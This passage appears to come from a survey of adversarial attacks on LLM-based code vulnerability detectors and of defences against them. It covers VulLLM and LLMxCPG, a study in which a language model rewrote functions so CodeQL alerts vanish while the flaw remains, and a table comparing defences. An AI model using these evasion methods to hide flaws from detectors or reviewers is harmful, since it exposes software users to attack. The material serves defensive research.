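An older approach, VulLLM, is meant to teach the model the cause of a flaw instead of a shortcut. Du and colleagues trained it in 2024 on three tasks at once: deciding whether a function is vulnerable, finding the vulnerable lines, and explaining the flaw. They identified the vulnerable lines from developers' repairs. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, checking each step against the published description of the flaw and the repaired code. They also randomly replaced 10% of the names in the training data.

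| Test on DiverseVul | F1 of UniXcoder | F1 of VulLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean code | 67.3% | 71.0% |
| Unused code inserted at random | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Guided renaming, first method | 25.0% | 33.2% |
| Guided renaming, second method | 4.4% | 16.9% |

Across these attacks and the same three on ReVeal, VulLLM's average F1 was 34.1%, compared with 20.3% for UniXcoder. Du and colleagues report this as a 68% improvement, but VulLLM still lost about half its clean score. On DiverseVul, inserted code lowered the two detectors' scores by almost the same amount, 28.7 and 29.5 points.

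We also can't credit the extra tasks with the whole advantage. VulLLM has 13 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as UniXcoder, and it was trained with random renaming, which resembles two of the attacks. When Du and colleagues trained versions without the extra tasks, average F1 on clean code fell from 66.5% to 60.4%. When they also removed the random renaming, F1 was 63.5%, so the two parts interact. They didn't attack any of these reduced versions.

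### Showing the detector only the relevant code

The detector in *LLMxCPG* selects the relevant code with a code property graph, which combines a program's syntax, the order in which its steps can run, and how its values depend on each other. One language model writes queries that search this graph for suspicious paths, such as the path from a number in a network message to an array. The system then adds all the code that influences the path, and a second model classifies the result. Selecting code this way reduced the amount of code by 68% to 91%, depending on the dataset.

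Since the extracted code contains no comments, edits to comments can't affect the classifier. The other edits had mixed effects on recall:

| Dataset | Original | Parameters renamed | Unused code added | Code moved to a new function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormAI (programs written by language models) | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| PrimeVul | 45.0% | 47.5% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| SVEN (code from real security repairs) | 95.3% | 69.8% | 62.8% | 86.8% |

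Only the results on FormAI, which the detector was trained on, clearly support the paper's conclusion that it is robust. On SVEN, which was new to the detector, adding unused code raised the share of missed vulnerabilities from 5% to 37%. Accuracy barely changed because false alarms fell, so accuracy alone would not have shown the increase in misses. The PrimeVul figures come from only 40 vulnerable functions, so a single function changes the miss rate by 2.5 percentage points.

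These tests also skipped the extraction step, where the approach might help or fail most. The researchers edited the extracted code, while an attacker would edit the original source. The graph search might then discard the unused code before it reached the classifier. But the edit might also mislead the model that writes the queries, so that the vulnerable lines never reach the classifier. In a sample of 25 wrong verdicts, 40% of the queries had targeted a different type of flaw.

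On clean code, skipping the extraction lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 48.8% on PrimeVul and from 60.2% to 50.8% on SVEN. These differences probably overstate the benefit of extraction, because the classifier was trained on extracted code and then tested on complete functions. The system covers only memory errors and integer overflows, and each scan uses two 32-billion-parameter models as well as the graph analysis.

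### Adding static analysis, fuzzing and human review

A static analyser can catch flaws that new names or comments hide from a language model, but it misses others. CodeQL, for example, relies on hand-written descriptions of what library functions do with the data they receive, and it fails to track the data where a description is missing or incomplete.

Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, tested how often this happens in ordinary-looking code, using 172 flaws that CodeQL had detected in real JavaScript packages. They showed a language model the alert, but nothing about how CodeQL works, and had it rewrite one function so that the change looked like routine maintenance. With three attempts per flaw, the model silenced 26.2% of the alerts at about 51 cents each. The researchers confirmed by hand that the flaws remained. When the same model tidied up the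 same functions without seeing the alerts, it silenced none.

Small changes such as adding intermediate variables almost never worked. All 70 successful rewrites exploited gaps in CodeQL's library descriptions, and 64 of them involved functions that CodeQL already partly covers. CodeQL and LLM detectors therefore have largely different weaknesses, so a rewrite that evades one may not evade the other. Adding a second analyser helps less. ODGen was built independently of CodeQL, but 74% of the rewrites within its scope evaded it too. Of the rewrites within the scope of CodeQL, ODGen and njsscan, 53% evaded all three.

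How a company combines the tools matters as much as which ones it uses. If it investigates whatever either the analyser or the model reports, an attacker has to evade both. If it uses the model to dismiss the analyser's false alarms, fooling the model is enough. The second arrangement saves developers' time, but the analyser can no longer catch vulnerabilities that the model misses.

An analyser also can't make up for a model's errors on flaws that the analyser has no rule for. *LLMxCPG* ran a scanner with a fixed set of rules on 50 of its samples, and the scanner detected none of the vulnerable ones. The paper attributes this to the scanner's short list of dangerous functions, since developers often wrap those functions in their own. Race conditions and design errors are hard to express as rules.

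A fuzzer ignores names and comments, but it mostly finds flaws that cause a visible failure, and it can't try every path through a program because the number of possible paths grows too fast.

Human reviewers are likely to notice the gibberish that optimisers produce. When Mu and colleagues asked six programmers to rate names changed by attacks, their scores were usually within a point of the automatic scores, which were mostly 1 or 2 out of 5. But the programmers knew they were judging names, and a reviewer reading a large pull request may look less closely. Reviewers have even less reason to object to the rewrites by Cao and colleagues, which resemble normal maintenance.

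Developers also tend to assume that a flaw is fixed once its alert disappears. GitHub counts a fix suggested by its Copilot Autofix tool as successful if the alert disappears, no new one appears and the tests still pass. A rewrite that keeps the flaw can meet all three conditions unless one of the tests triggers that flaw.

### The defences compared

"Tested adaptively" means that the attacker could respond to the defended detector.

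| Defence | Edits covered | Effect on clean code | Running cost | Tested adaptively? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting comments and preprocessor lines | All edits to that text, but not renaming or unreachable code | Small changes in recall and false alarms; loses true comments | Negligible | No, but deleted text can't reach the model |
| Telling the model to distrust comments | Misleading comments | Unclear | None | Yes, with limited protection |
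| Separate code-only analysis, or filtering comments | Misleading comments | Filtering also removes true claims about unseen code | One more model call | Yes, with substantial protection |
| Two passes | Misleading comments | Probably more false alarms | Twice the model calls | No |
| Anomaly warnings | Comments that match known patterns | False alarms not measured | Negligible | No |
| Static-analysis hints | Any, if the analyser still finds the flaw | False alarms not measured | One run of the analyser | No |
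| Voting over renamed copies | Renaming, slightly | Not reported | Five model calls | No |
| EP-Shield | Renaming | Wrongly flags 3.9% of functions as attacked | An additional 7-billion-parameter model | No |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Mainly comments and preprocessor lines; renaming gets worse | Recall falls by 6.3 points | Training only | Yes |
| VulLLM | Renaming and unused code, partly | Higher F1 than UniXcoder | A 13-billion-parameter model | For renaming only |
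| LLMxCPG | Comments fully; others vary by dataset | Higher accuracy than on complete functions | Two 32-billion-parameter models and graph analysis | No |
| Separate static analyser | Renaming and ordinary comments | Adds its own false alarms | One run of the analyser | Partly: rewrites responded to its alerts |

### What robustness costs on clean code

Adversarial fine-tuning lowered recall on clean code, but deleting comments did not, so making a detector more robust doesn't always make it less accurate. Wu and colleagues found that clean accuracy and robustness are largely unrelated, but they compared different models, so their finding doesn't establish whether making a given model more robust lowers its accuracy.

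A defence that discards useful evidence, such as accurate names and comments, will probably make detection somewhat worse. Removing text that mostly distracts the model does no harm and may even improve detection.

Whether a given cost is worth paying depends on how much code is under attack. If an attacker has edited a share *a* of the vulnerable functions, the detector's overall recall is

(1 − *a*) × recall on clean code + *a* × recall on attacked code.

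For Llama 3.1 8B, adversarial fine-tuning raised recall under all five edits from 31.0% × 0.13% ≈ 0.04% to 24.7% × 3.88% ≈ 0.96%, but lowered recall on clean code by 6.3 points. It therefore improves overall recall only if attackers have edited more than 87% of the vulnerable functions. If attackers can only add comments, the threshold is about 49%. Against those attackers, the filter that deletes comments works better than fine-tuning no matter what share of the functions they have edited, because it blocks the same attack and Llama's recall on clean code rose to 33.7% with the filter.

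This calculation treats all flaws as equally harmful. A deliberately hidden flaw is probably more dangerous than an accidental one, but if attackers have edited 1% of the vulnerable functions, it would have to do about 680 times as much harm to justify the training.
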